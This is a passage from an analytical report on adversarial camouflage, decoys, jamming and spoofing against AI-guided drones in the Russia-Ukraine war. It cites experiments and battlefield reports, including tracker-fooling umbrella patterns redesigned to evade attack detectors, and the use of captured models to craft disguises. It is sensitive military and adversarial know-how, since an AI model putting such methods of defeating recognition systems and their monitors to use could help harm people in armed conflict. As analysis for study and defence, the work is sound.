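Conspicuous patterns have a drawback in a war where a human often selects the target, because a pilot will notice a truck with a brightly coloured square on its roof even if the software fails to detect it.

Several recent projects therefore try to mislead software without attracting human attention. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack* changes a vehicle's appearance to suit its surroundings, but it edits images without modelling the vehicle's shape, materials or changes in viewpoint. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) restricts its patterns to a fixed camouflage palette, which brings them closer to what armies already paint on equipment.

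Such restrictions can weaken a pattern. In one of Shrestha and colleagues' comparisons, SegFormer-B0 lost 4.2 percent of vehicles to an unrestricted pattern, but only 0.1 percent to a pattern of the same size that had to be printable and resemble an existing design. Both numbers are low because the patterns were smaller than in the main experiment. Still, an army that wants its camouflage to work on both people and software may have to accept a weaker effect on the software.

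### Attacks on target lock

In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) attacked drones that follow a selected person at a steady distance. The tracker works like a target lock and draws a box around whatever matches its stored picture of the person. If the box shrinks, as it would when the person moves away, the drone flies closer. The researchers printed patterns on umbrellas that made the tracker shrink its box to a small part of the umbrella, so the drone approached.

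For safety, the researchers first carried a drone by hand, following its tracker's commands from starting distances of 6 to 12 metres. They knew the parameters of every tracker they tested this way. For two of the trackers, they printed umbrellas designed to keep working as the drone got closer, and these brought it within half a metre every time. Simpler umbrellas never brought it that close, but most of them drew it to within 6 metres every time.

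They then flew three commercial drones whose software they did not know, ten times each. The DJI Mini 4 Pro, starting 12 metres away, came within 9 metres in six flights and never hit the umbrella. Two lighter models, the DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1, crashed into it in six and eight flights respectively, but these drones normally follow at only about 2 metres. Only one of the umbrella designs worked on the three commercial drones.

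The strongest umbrellas were also the most specialised. In video tests, they averaged 54 percent against the tracker the researchers designed them for and 4 percent against others, on a score that combines strict and lenient definitions of success. The simpler umbrellas averaged 34 and 13 percent.

A recognition model that misses a truck in one frame can still detect it in the next. Target lock relies on a tracker that bases each search on its last result, so an error can carry over from frame to frame until the lock has moved to something else. The pilot can restore the lock by selecting the target again, but only while the radio link works.

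Timing also matters, because the person opens the umbrella after the drone has stored its template, whereas a truck's paint is usually there when the pilot selects the truck. The paint then becomes part of the template and may even make the truck easier to follow.

The umbrella attack makes a drone come closer, so it is no direct defence against attack drones, which are supposed to reach their target. But the underlying failure, a bounding box that settles on the wrong part of the image, could shift the point of impact.

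Trackers have weak points besides the picture. *Banshee* (2026) describes an attack that uses sound to make a tracker switch targets when its camera is on a gimbal, a motorised mount that keeps the view steady. Training the model on new paint schemes would not prevent this attack.

### Defences

Xie and colleagues also tested software meant to detect attacks on a tracker. One program, PercepGuard, checks whether the tracker's box moves and changes size as a pedestrian's would. It raised an alarm in 61 percent of attacks with the original patterns and in less than 1 percent of normal cases. The researchers then redesigned the patterns to produce plausible movement, and the alarm rate for attacks fell to 3 percent.

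Another program, VOGUES, compares the tracker's box with the output of a separate detector and checks the person's posture. Its alarm rate fell from 89 to 52 percent after the patterns were redesigned in a similar way. However, it raised an alarm in 66 percent of cases with an ordinary umbrella, so it was partly reacting to the umbrella itself. The redesigned patterns remained effective against the trackers. Their success rate fell by at most about ten points on any tracker, and rose on one.

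Protection against the first pattern therefore carried over poorly to the next. This is a hard test for a defence, because the designers of the patterns knew how it worked and aimed their new patterns at it. An opponent who sees only that a pattern has stopped working would need longer to find another that works.

Some protection may carry over to patterns that weren't designed to evade it. *APRICOT* (2019), a collection of photographs of printed patterns in everyday settings, includes tests in which software could flag the patterns with or without prior knowledge of the attack. But flagging a pattern doesn't restore detection of the vehicle underneath. Woo and Lee cite a comparison of defences in which accuracy at locating patterns did not reliably predict how well the detector worked afterwards. Shrestha and colleagues say printable patterns may be harder to spot because they contain less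 fine detail, though they did not test this.

Retraining is the defence most relevant to how long a model stays useful, but there is less evidence for it. Woo and Lee recommend training detectors on images with patterns on and around vehicles, but did not try it. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage* presents its designs as useful for such training. Shrestha and colleagues tested no defence, and Xie and colleagues knew of no such training for trackers.

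Retraining a model on a known pattern should be fairly easy. The model's maker can take one clear photograph of the pattern and paste it into thousands of training images, as researchers do when they test an attack. Teaching the model to ignore patterns it has never seen is harder, and the PercepGuard results are a reason not to count on it.

Combining sensors may also help, because a thermal camera registers heat, and a pattern that relies on colour may not appear in its image at all. All five experiments with measured results used ordinary colour images, so they don't show how many missed vehicles a thermal camera would recover. A second sensor also doesn't guarantee detection. Xie and colleagues cite a 2021 attack on self-driving cars that was designed to hide an object from both the camera and the lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

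### The Marines and Project Maven

Two older cases involved no calculated patterns. In the first, a squad of US Marines spent a day finding ways past a system for detecting people that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had developed. *Marines Outwitted an AI Security Camera by Hiding in a Cardboard Box* (Hauptman, 2023) retells the story from Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds*.

According to Business Insider, the developers spent six days training the system with the Marines. They then put the robot carrying it in the middle of a traffic circle, and eight Marines tried to touch it without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and another walked behind branches from a fir tree.

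This anecdote includes no detection rates, but it shows that an opponent can fool a model without having a copy of it. The Marines only had to guess that it had learned what walking people look like. A human guard would probably have been suspicious of laughter coming from a cardboard box. More recently, *VFACamou* (2026) presents clothing intended to mislead both software and human observers as a drone's distance and viewpoint change.

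The other case concerns Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in drone and satellite images. The Kyiv Independent relayed figures from Bloomberg in 2024: soldiers correctly identified tanks 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven, or 30 percent in snow. Snow, a natural distribution shift, roughly halved Maven's accuracy, while the adversarial roof pattern in Shrestha and colleagues' simulation lowered no detector's score by more than 2.6 percentage points beyond the control.

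In Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book about Maven, said the software was not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks when Russia invaded in February 2022. She said the Americans collected more satellite images and retrained it overnight, using the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of her book, adds that the software also had trouble with tanks whose turrets had been blown off, and that training one algorithm could take 10,000 labelled images.

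The 30 percent figure appeared two years after that retraining began. Either the quick corrections did not solve the snow problem, or the figure came from an older test. Maven did become more useful in the meantime. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the same book, reports that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong early in the programme. By May 2022, an American army corps was regularly using it to pass possible targets to Ukraine, with a record of 267 in one day, though that count does not measure how many were correct.

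Jungle backgrounds caused problems as well as snow. Models that succeeded 70 percent of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30 percent of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. R&D World describes a similar result from a 2018 Caltech study, in which software for finding animals worked very well at the camera sites where researchers had trained it and poorly at new ones.

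Moving recognition onto the drone has been harder still. Manson told Bateman that American attempts had not succeeded. Algorithms trained on images of Chinese ships could sometimes recognise a destroyer, but they arrived late and were difficult to fit into many different types of drone. Some of that failure was organisational, so it is weak evidence of what Ukrainian makers can achieve with simpler drones.

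### What the experiments leave out

Most of the researchers who designed these patterns knew the parameters of the model they were trying to fool. A Russian unit facing a new Ukrainian drone would not know them unless it captured a drone intact and extracted the model. Experiments with a known model therefore probably overstate how well calculated patterns would work for an opponent. They may also understate what an opponent could achieve by other means, because researchers who optimise colours on a flat sheet do not test materials such as cardboard boxes and branches.

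The detectors are not typical of those used on drones either. YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN are old, and the RAND researchers did not test the small, low-power networks that fit on cheap guidance computers. Shrestha and colleagues tested one small network, YOLOv8n, and their patterns made it lose only 4 to 6 percent of vehicles.

Testing clean patterns on undamaged vehicles is another simplification. Mud could cover enough of a pattern to ruin it, but it could also hide the vehicle. The Jeep in the desert raised dust and reflected the sun, which made it harder to detect but also distorted the patterns. Damage is a separate problem that the roof pattern experiments don't cover. A model may overlook a burnt or broken tank that still works, or send a drone after one that doesn't.

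The experiments also provide little evidence about three-dimensional decoys. RAND's patterns attracted false detections, but they were flat sheets, while an inflatable tank has a turret, a gun and a shadow. A detector trained on real tanks might mistake an inflatable tank for a real one even without any adversarial design.

Finally, most of these tests score images individually, while a drone's camera captures hundreds during an approach. Hiding a truck in one frame out of twenty may not affect the attack, because the tracker can keep following it through the missed frame, but a pattern that fails in most frames could still save the truck if it works in the few where the software selects its target. Crews in the field would also hang the camouflage crookedly, cover it with equipment or leave it off, and they would change it after seeing which vehicles survived.

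## Camouflage and decoys reported from the war

In late May 2026, photographs of Russian military trucks covered in black-and-white stripes began to circulate on Telegram. The public evidence on whether the paint works consists mostly of photographs and comments by people who have not published any test of it, such as a count of how many painted vehicles a detector misses.

### The striped trucks

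*Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026), an article on the military news site TWZ, described two patterns on heavy KamAZ and Ural trucks. One has fairly straight stripes like a zebra's, and the other has swirling, leaf-like shapes. Both cover most of the vehicle, including the wheels and tyres. The painters may have just added white over the usual dark green. The idea resembles dazzle camouflage, which the British navy introduced in 1917 to make German submarine crews misjudge a ship's course and speed.

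According to Russian accounts, the paint is supposed to defeat the Hornet drone. www1.ru's *"Zebra" vs. Hornet UAV* (2026) makes this claim about a KamAZ truck, as does a Russian blogger quoted in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a repost of a France 24 article. The Hornet is an American-made polystyrene attack drone with a reported price of $6,000, according to Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty. Ukraine began using it in spring 2026 and has sent it against supply trucks as part of a campaign reaching up to 200 kilometres behind the front. Its software can flag possible targets, the operator selects one, and the drone completes the attack by itself.

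Neither Russian account cites an order or a test, but the explanation is plausible because the paint appeared on supply trucks just as Ukraine was stepping up attacks on supply roads. If it is correct, Russian units responded within about three months of the Hornet's arrival. That interval can't yet be counted as a countermeasure delay, because the delay ends only when the opponent fields something that works.

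The swirling pattern was probably not a response to a retrained Hornet model, although RFE/RL suggested it might be Russia's next countermeasure. Newdick showed both swirls and stripes on 1 June, only days after the first reports of stripes. Ukraine had hardly had time to retrain the model, let alone Russia to notice and respond. Where Newdick's captions name the truck, the stripes are on a KamAZ and the swirls on a Ural, so two workshops may simply have chosen different patterns.

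### How long one paint scheme could work

Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that a recognition model learns to associate colours, patterns and textures with labels. For Russian trucks, those features could include forest-green paint and the letter Z, a symbol of the invasion. He said dazzle paint would "certainly have an effect" on the model if its training images contained no dazzle patterns.

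Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, agreed that the paint might work better than many people realise, but not for long. He told RFE/RL that Ukraine would have to retrain the model on thousands of images of painted vehicles, after which Russia could change the pattern and the cycle would start again. In the alternating-moves model, a paint scheme that works at first stays useful for the update lag U, the time from its appearance until the corrected model reaches the drones.

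Both experts based their views on how training works, and neither reported a test on the Hornet's software. Any effect could also be small. In the simulation by Shrestha and colleagues, a printed roof pattern barely affected the four detectors. But paint on the whole truck changes far more of the image and would also be visible to a drone approaching from the side.

The need for thousands of images may slow Ukraine down less than it seems. Developers can make many of them from a few photographs, and Newdick notes that they can train such software quickly in a digital environment. They could also train the model on hundreds of invented patterns at once, which might teach it to rely more on a truck's shape than its colours. Newdick says it is unclear how hard it would be to handle an endless supply of new patterns.

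A new paint pattern can make a training set incomplete, but Russia has to repaint every truck to protect the whole fleet. If Ukraine needs a week to correct the model and Russia needs a month to repaint its trucks, most of the trucks will carry a pattern the model already recognizes most of the time.

### People, heat and retraining

The paint's most obvious weakness is that people can see it easily. Newdick says a striped truck is far more conspicuous than a green one, so the paint helps only where no Ukrainian is likely to look, even through a camera. Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology initiative, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises a strike.

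A human can't choose a truck without noticing it, though. RFE/RL says the Hornet's design could let one operator supervise several drones. Suppose the software flags 80 percent of ordinary trucks and 40 percent of striped ones, and the operator notices any truck that appears in the video he is watching. With one drone, he finds every truck regardless of its paint. With four drones, he can watch each video only a quarter of the time, so the chance of finding an ordinary truck is

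0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 85 percent,

and the chance of finding a striped one is

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 55 percent.

These figures are illustrative, but they show why paint could help against an operator who relies on the software to search, even if the same paint is useless against a pilot watching one screen.

Infrared cameras may also defeat the paint. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, told France 24 that dazzle paint would offer very little protection against a drone that relies mainly on heat. Newdick also expects the patterns to work less well against infrared, especially at longer wavelengths. But Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, said the result depends on how the drone combines its cameras, and on whether the paint itself reduces the truck's heat signature or is used with thermal camouflage.

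Ukraine could also use the paint to identify targets. Anatolii Khrapchynskyi, an aviation expert and development director at a Ukrainian defence company, told the broadcaster 24 Kanal that the pattern would be a good targeting aid once added to the database. He said the stripes stand out against summer greenery and that camouflage also indicates which army a vehicle belongs to. A class label such as "truck" doesn't indicate the army, so a model trained to find the stripes might distinguish Russian trucks from others more reliably than before.

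Marijan warned that a model trained too heavily on one pattern may flag things that resemble it, such as a logo on a civilian van or a design on a building. Russia could also stop using the pattern, or paint it on wrecks to attract drones.

### Whether the paint worked

No one appears to have published a count of the striped trucks that Ukrainian software found or missed. The available evidence consists of opinions, several from people with a stake in the answer.

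Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, mocked the striped paint on Russian vehicles on Army TV on 3 June. "We will hit these zebras, ostriches, rhinos, whatever they paint themselves as," he said, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says*. ta3's *„Zebry“ na fronte* (2026), a Slovak television station's report on the same interview, adds that he considers the accuracy of the attack decisive, not the look of the vehicle. His remarks address whether a drone can hit a striped truck once someone has selected it, but not whether the software would overlook the truck during a search. Kolesnyk also has good reason to persuade Russian drivers that their paint is useless.

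Russian outlets have the opposite incentive, yet one Russian blogger quoted by Modern Ghana thought the paint was unlikely to have any effect on modern algorithms, though he added that only combat experience would settle the matter. Brave1's spokesperson told RFE/RL that Russia keeps testing new camouflage and Ukraine keeps adapting, but would not discuss specifics. That answer doesn't show whether Ukraine had retrained its models or had found no need to.

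The photographs prove that someone painted the trucks. They don't show how many were painted or whether the paint saved any of them. Videos of successful strikes would also be misleading, because a drone that overlooks a truck doesn't film its destruction. Even if the paint halved the number of trucks the software found, every published clip of a striped truck could still show it being destroyed.

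Analysts could test the striped paint by taking footage from drones with the same software version, having people mark all the trucks, and counting how many striped and ordinary trucks the software flagged. If it normally flags 80 percent and the paint reduces this to 60 percent, about 80 trucks of each kind would be enough to detect the difference four times out of five. Ukraine probably has the footage to do this, but publishing the results would help Russian units choose their next pattern.

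Later reports add only indirect evidence. In July, Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) repeated Humphreys's argument about missing training images without reporting any result from the front. In September, Rozouvan's *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (2026) cited a defence source as saying that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, mostly with AI guidance and targeting. Those three months began just after the stripes appeared, so Ukraine evidently did not give up on the software, and the paint can't have made it worthless. But the source gave no hit rate and referred to targets inside Russia, while the reports of striped trucks came mainly from roads in occupied Ukraine.

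After trying painted stripes, Russian forces began to disguise supply trucks as civilian vehicles, UNITED24 Media reported. They may have been disappointed with the paint or trying several ideas at once.

Retraining cannot safely counter a civilian disguise. Developers can add striped trucks to the training images without much risk, since few other vehicles look like them. If they teach the model to attack trucks that look civilian, it will also select real civilian trucks, which use the same roads. De Cubber said that a model trained on military buses should not generalize to school buses. The better the disguise, the more the decision to attack depends on other evidence, such as where the truck loaded its cargo.

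### Tyres on bombers

In about August 2023, car tyres appeared on the wings and fuselages of Russian bombers and strike aircraft. Newdick reproduces a satellite image, taken on 28 August, of a Tu-95MS bomber with tyres on it at the Engels-2 air base. TWZ suggested at the time that the tyres were meant to confuse Ukrainian cruise missiles and drones that compare the camera's view with a stored picture of the target.

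A year later, Schuyler Moore used the tyres as an example in a discussion of AI models and data. She was then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East. She said that with tyres on top of the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane".

Newdick treats Moore's remark as confirmation of TWZ's theory. The remark is good evidence that tyres can mislead recognition models, because Moore was a senior official who knew the field and had no obvious reason to flatter the Russian air force. However, she did not name the models, give error rates or describe a Ukrainian weapon that had missed an aircraft because of tyres, so her remark doesn't show how often the method has worked in the war.

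The correction also depends on the software. A weapon that compares its view with a stored picture may need only a new picture that includes the tyres. The developers of a recognition model would have to add examples with tyres and retrain it. In both cases, the ground crew can rearrange the tyres the next morning. Newdick recounts that Moore also warned that programmers could spend a lot of time on such a problem and gain very little once the pattern changed.

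### Painted outlines and dummies

Tyres make a real aircraft harder to recognise, while a decoy gives the enemy something else to attack. Russia has painted outlines of aircraft and submarines at its bases to lure missiles onto empty concrete, according to RFE/RL. An outline costs little and may look convincing in a picture taken from directly above, but it looks flat from a lower angle, casts no shadow and gives off no engine heat.

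An inflatable or wooden dummy has the right shape from more directions, but its surface may still look wrong up close, and it stays cold unless someone heats it. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* reports a claim by Ukraine's defence ministry that its software distinguishes real equipment from decoys by checking an object's geometry, surface texture and heat.

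The ministry's claim is plausible for crude decoys. A painted outline should fail all three checks, and an unheated inflatable tank should fail at least the heat check. But the ministry gives no figures for how many decoys its software rejects or how many real vehicles it rejects by mistake. Stricter checks waste fewer drones on decoys but also miss more real tanks, because a tank that has stood under a net all night with its engine off may also look cold and oddly shaped.

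A decoy can pay for itself even if it fools only some of the drones that see it. A Hornet costs $6,000. If a dummy truck costs $1,000 and stands until a Hornet hits it, Ukraine loses six times as much as Russia, not counting the real truck that the drone might have destroyed. If only one in six Hornets that see a dummy attacks it, and the others go on to find real targets, the main effect is that the dummy stands longer before it absorbs a drone, and Russia still loses nothing by putting it out.

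### Two statements from CSIS

In the main findings of its study, CSIS says AI software counters decoys and camouflage, but it also lists difficulty in tracking camouflaged targets among the limitations that force Ukraine's army and industry to introduce AI gradually. The main findings also report that recognition range has grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and to two kilometres in the best conditions. Longer range does not show that a model can tell a decoy from a real tank, since it may also mistake one for the other from further away.

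The Avengers team has validation images of camouflaged tanks, which CSIS says help it assess false alarms. These images would be a suitable test of how well the model handles camouflage, but the study reports no scores from them. It therefore shows that Ukrainian developers take camouflage seriously, but not whether they have overcome it.

The statement that camouflage remains a problem has more support. CSIS's information comes largely from officials and manufacturers, who would normally prefer to emphasise what their products can do. Moore's remark about tyres and the larger losses in the experiments also support the statement. CSIS qualifies its own claim of success by adding that the models need continuous new data from the battlefield as the enemy refines its methods.

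The two statements can both be true if the software handles only disguises like those in its training data. Neither includes a detection rate, so how much worse the software performs against new disguises is unknown.

### The recovered Molniya software

An opponent can improve its disguises much faster if it has the targeting model it is trying to fool. Ukraine came close to having such a model in summer 2026, when its investigators recovered unencrypted software from Russian Molniya drones, which are small fixed-wing attack drones.

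On 6 July, one of these drones killed a 19-year-old student and two men near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. The New York Times published an investigation on 24 August, based on interviews with Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators. Meduza's summary of the investigation, *NYT* (2026), says the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. The Molniyas that investigators examined had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. They contained Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, civilian modules that cost a few hundred dollars.

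The investigators believe that operators programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where its software would choose a final target, such as a propane tank. Before reaching the station, the drone failed to clear an apartment building and hit a wall, and the explosion killed people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The immediate failure was therefore in avoiding an obstacle, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that a disguise misled the recognition model.

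The drone's computer was unencrypted, so investigators could view the terrain images it used for navigation and the code that specified its targets. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) says the code showed which types of objects the system had learned to recognise and attack.

The accounts differ on which drone this information came from. Meduza refers to the computer in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia. Digi.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* says Ukraine analysed computers from drones that had not exploded, while Tom's Hardware mentions modules both from the attack and from intact test drones. All three retell the same newspaper investigation, so their agreement on other points is not independent confirmation. New York Times reporters saw some of the evidence directly.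 They photographed the computers in two other wrecks, and Nvidia confirmed that the pictures showed its product.

The published evidence establishes only that Ukrainian experts read the list of targets and looked at the images. None of these accounts reports that they ran the recognition model or tested disguises on it. They may have done so, since a computer that recognises targets without a radio link must store the model's parameters, and nothing on this one was encrypted.

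### What capture does to shelf life

Even a list of a Russian model's targets is useful to Ukraine, because it shows which objects to cover or move, such as propane tanks at a petrol station. A working copy of the model is much more useful, because Ukraine can test whether the model still detects a disguised object. With the model's parameters, Ukraine can also calculate adversarial patterns, as most researchers did in the experiments.

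Suppose each new disguise has a one-in-20 chance of working, so finding a good one takes 20 attempts on average. An army that tries one disguise a week on real trucks and sees which survive will need about 20 weeks, and it will lose trucks along the way. With a captured copy of the targeting model, it could make the same 20 attempts in a day or two. It would then have to test the best disguise outdoors before painting its trucks, because many patterns that work on a screen fail on a real vehicle.

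In the earlier example, the alternating-moves formula gave an average hit rate of 64 percent for a countermeasure delay of six weeks and an update lag of one week. If capturing a model lets the enemy cut the delay to two weeks, the average falls to 57 percent. The model's maker would have to correct each version in a little over two days to get back to 64 percent.

An army that launches drones in large numbers should expect the enemy to capture some. Meduza reports that several of the Russian drones failed to detonate and stayed largely intact. Ukraine's 10,000 Hornets in three months amount to about 110 a day. If, for illustration, one in 1,000 came down in usable condition on Russian-held ground, Russia would get one about every nine days.

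A captured copy of a model becomes less useful to the enemy when a new version replaces it, but it is hard to predict by how much. In the experiments, a pattern designed against one model had much less effect on a larger model from the same family. A version retrained from the captured one might keep more of its weaknesses, but nobody has published a test of this on targeting models. The Ukrainian practice of training small, specialised models could also limit the damage from a capture, because a disguise that defeats one company's software may not defeat another's.

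### How much encryption helps

Ukrainian makers encrypt the AI software on their drones. According to CSIS, Russia can copy a hardware design within weeks, but the encryption significantly slows its efforts to develop equivalent software. CSIS describes the encryption mainly as protection against copying and gives no example of a captured Ukrainian module that Russian engineers tried and failed to read.

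Encrypting a drone's targeting model can stop an opponent from reading its parameters, which makes it much harder to calculate a camouflage pattern that fools the model. But the drone still has to decrypt the model to use it. If a captured drone starts up normally, its new owners could put a disguised vehicle in front of the camera and see whether the drone locks on. Preventing this requires an additional safeguard, such as a key that the drone loses when it shuts down. CSIS does not say whether Ukrainian drones have such a safeguard.

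Encryption can't hide a model that is already public. CSIS reports that Ukrainian engineers save time and money by building on open-source software and existing computer vision models. Russian engineers can download the same models and look for disguises that fool them, though those disguises may fail against a version trained further on Ukrainian footage.

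## Jamming and spoofing: how long a fix lasts

Retraining a recognition model does nothing against jamming, because a jammer cuts the radio link without changing the camera image. Spoofing can change the image by leading the drone to the wrong place, but if the target is not in view there, even a perfect model cannot find it.

The fix depends on which signal is under attack. Drone makers can move the control link to other frequencies, rewrite the receiver's software to reject false commands, or replace the radio with a fibre-optic cable. To counter interference with satellite navigation, they can fit better antennas or have the drone navigate by camera. Some of these fixes need only new software, but others need a new part in every drone.

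### Radio control of small attack drones

In 2023, drones flew on a few standard frequencies. Both armies built jammers for those frequencies and moved their own drones to others. Ukrainska Pravda's *A shield against FPV drones* gives figures for one part of the front in 2025 from Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who now advises Ukraine's president on defence technology. About 20 percent of Russian drones there used 400 to 490 MHz, 30 percent used 720 to 1,020 MHz, and the rest used 2.1 to 2.3 GHz. A jammer covering only the middle band would not have affected 70 percent of them.

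Istek, a Ukrainian soldier who leads electronic warfare in the Khartiia Brigade, told the newspaper about a drone that hit his unit because nobody could jam it. The unit examined the drone's chip and found that it supported frequencies from 300 to 1,100 MHz. Russian crews flying on 700 or 900 MHz could therefore move anywhere in that range by changing the firmware, the software that runs the drone's electronics. The brigade orders jammers for such bands in advance, but it can't get enough of them at once. Drone crews can usually change software faster than defenders can get new transmitters, and the newspaper's sources agreed that drone crews had the initiative.

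Ukrainian operators also learned to imitate the pilot's control signal and order a Russian drone to stop its motors or flip over. According to a Swedish master sergeant writing on the website of the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences, a group that had started out collecting donations for Russian units responded by modifying ELRS, the open-source software that links a drone's receiver to the pilot's hand controller. It named the modified software TLRS in August 2024, at version 5.2, and released the tenth version almost a year later. The group said its new method of hopping between frequencies made the signal harder to fake. TLRS also kept the motors running for longer after the drone lost contact and disabled the command that stops them in flight.

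This last change also stopped pilots from switching off the motors once they had armed the drone, and some people got hurt. A regression test of the off switch would have revealed the problem, though the developers may have known about it and accepted the risk.

The same group maintains TBF, a modified version of the flight-control software Betaflight. Version 7.7, released on 16 December 2025, reportedly warns the pilot when the drone receives a stop command, so a failed spoofing attempt can alert him that a Ukrainian counter-drone team is nearby.

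The group released updates every month or even every two weeks, and its developers seemed to know which version still worked best in which area. So an older version could still be the best choice in one sector even if it was useless in another. The Swedish author knows of at least 25 builds of such software, not counting Ukrainian ones, and says around four received regular updates during 2025.

Schwennesen's *Eyewitness to war* describes a January 2026 visit to a Ukrainian drone workshop, where technical experts found that Ukraine's own modified software had proved remarkably resistant to Russian jamming. The software shows the pilot when he is being jammed and can switch channels automatically. In theory an opponent could spoof it, but Russian units seemed much better at jamming signals than at imitating them.

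Video was more vulnerable to jamming. Russian jammers on high ground search for the drone's video signal and fill the pilot's screen with static. Ukrainian crews have moved some video to less common frequencies, including ones where satellite traffic helps to hide it. Digital video resists jamming better than analogue but costs more and has a longer delay. Schwennesen says the difference between a delay of 20 and 100 milliseconds can decide whether an attack succeeds. At 20 metres a second, for example, a drone travels another 1.6 metres in the extra 80 milliseconds before the pilot sees each image.

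Russia can also counter jamming without updating its drones. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans (2026) report in *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* that units such as the Rubicon Centre hunt Ukrainian jammers and drone operators. Destroying a jammer restores every frequency it was blocking.

### Satellite navigation on the Geran

The Geran is Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed, a long-range drone that originally flew a programmed route to a fixed target. It combines satellite navigation with an inertial unit, which estimates the drone's position from its measured movements. Small errors in those measurements add up, so the drone occasionally needs an outside reference.

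The drone's main protection against jamming is an antenna with several elements. The receiver multiplies the signal from each element by an adjustable weight and adds the results. It cancels a jammer by setting the weights so that the sum is zero for signals from the jammer's direction. Each jammer adds one equation, and n weights can satisfy n − 1 such equations without all being zero. Four elements can therefore cancel three jammers, and eight can cancel seven.

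CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* dates the antenna changes from wreckage and other evidence. The first Gerans had a four-element Iranian antenna, and a four-element Russian one replaced it in mid-2023. Other Russian weapons had eight-element antennas by March 2024, but it is unclear whether the Geran did. Ukraine's monthly interception rate for Gerans rose from 77 percent in February 2024 to 97 percent in May. An apparent Russian technical report attributed the rise to a flaw in the eight-element antenna, which seems to have been two four-element modules side by side, and recommended a circular layout instead.

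By January 2025, the Geran carried a circular antenna from China. A Chinese version with 16 elements had appeared by March, and another with a different layout came about three months later. Russian versions with eight, 12 and finally 16 elements also appeared that year.

CSIS concludes that Russian engineers respond within weeks. Its best example is a Geran that Ukrainian forces shot down on 15 October 2025, a week after workers installed its satellite receiver. That shows how quickly a finished drone reached the battlefield, but not how long it takes to notice a problem and to design and order a new part. The antenna dates suggest a slower process. If the Russian report was right about the flaw, the correction may have taken up to eight months from the peak in interceptions, and even in 2025 the new Chinese designs were two or three months apart.

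In early 2026, after the upgrades, a Ukrainian Air Force official said that electronic warfare could still neutralise nearly half the Gerans in some night attacks.

In 2026, Russia added a different kind of fix, a system called Susanin that navigates by comparing the camera's view with stored images. Ukraine's military intelligence service described it on 5 October. According to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian Geran-4 and Geran-5 gain terrain-matching navigation* (2026), Russian crews load pictures of the planned route into the drone before launch. The computer finds the place in those pictures that best matches the camera's view and corrects the course. Beskrestnov said ordinary Google images were good enough for basic orientation and that Russia had already used similar technology on smaller drones, including the Lancet and Molniya.

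The Geran-4 uses Susanin alongside satellite and inertial navigation. In *Geran-5 K5-K and Russia's Bet on Susanin Jamming-Resistant Navigation*, Kryzhanivska (2026) explains that if Susanin finds no reliable match at a planned checkpoint, the drone flies on to the next one using inertial navigation. Satellite data, when available, narrows the area Susanin has to search. A spoofed position could therefore make it search the wrong part of the map, but the drone's designers can guard against this by checking each navigation source against the others. *DeepSIM*, a 2020 study cited in *Exploring the best way for UAV visual localization* (2025), used satellite imagery for this kind of check to detect false satellite-navigation signals.

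### Stored maps can become outdated too

Camera navigation avoids jamming, but like target recognition, it depends on information collected before take-off, which may be out of date. Updating the navigation images is easier than retraining a model because a crew can load newer ones before the next launch, but somebody still has to obtain them.

Kryzhanivska lists new buildings, floods and cleared forests among the changes that can make stored images outdated. Fog and heavy rain hide the ground, while water, snowfields and open steppe have few landmarks. Planners place checkpoints at the edges of such areas or omit the checkpoints, and the drone has to rely on its inertial unit.

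In *Localization Is Sufficient for GPS-Denied Aerial Navigation* (2026), Gao and colleagues measured the effect of outdated maps in a simulation. A drone started at an unknown position and had to reach a known goal using only a downward-facing camera and an old map. Their method tracked many possible positions and gave more weight to those whose map pictures resembled the camera's view. A more conventional method committed to a single position and planned a route from it.

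| Method | Success with mild map changes | Success after a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Many possible positions | 91% | 60% |
| Best policy trained by trial and error | 76% | 36% |
| One position and a planned route | 51% | 8% |

The two tests differed in location as well as in how much had changed, so the age of the map may not explain the whole drop. The drones also had no inertial navigation, which makes the test harder than a Geran's flight. Still, the way a drone handles uncertainty clearly matters, because the conventional method lost more than four-fifths of its successes while the best one lost a third.

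The mathematics behind the study explains when more pictures help. For a drone at position p, the average evidence that one picture provides against a wrong position p + Δ is

D(p, Δ) = Δ_like(p, Δ) − δ(p).

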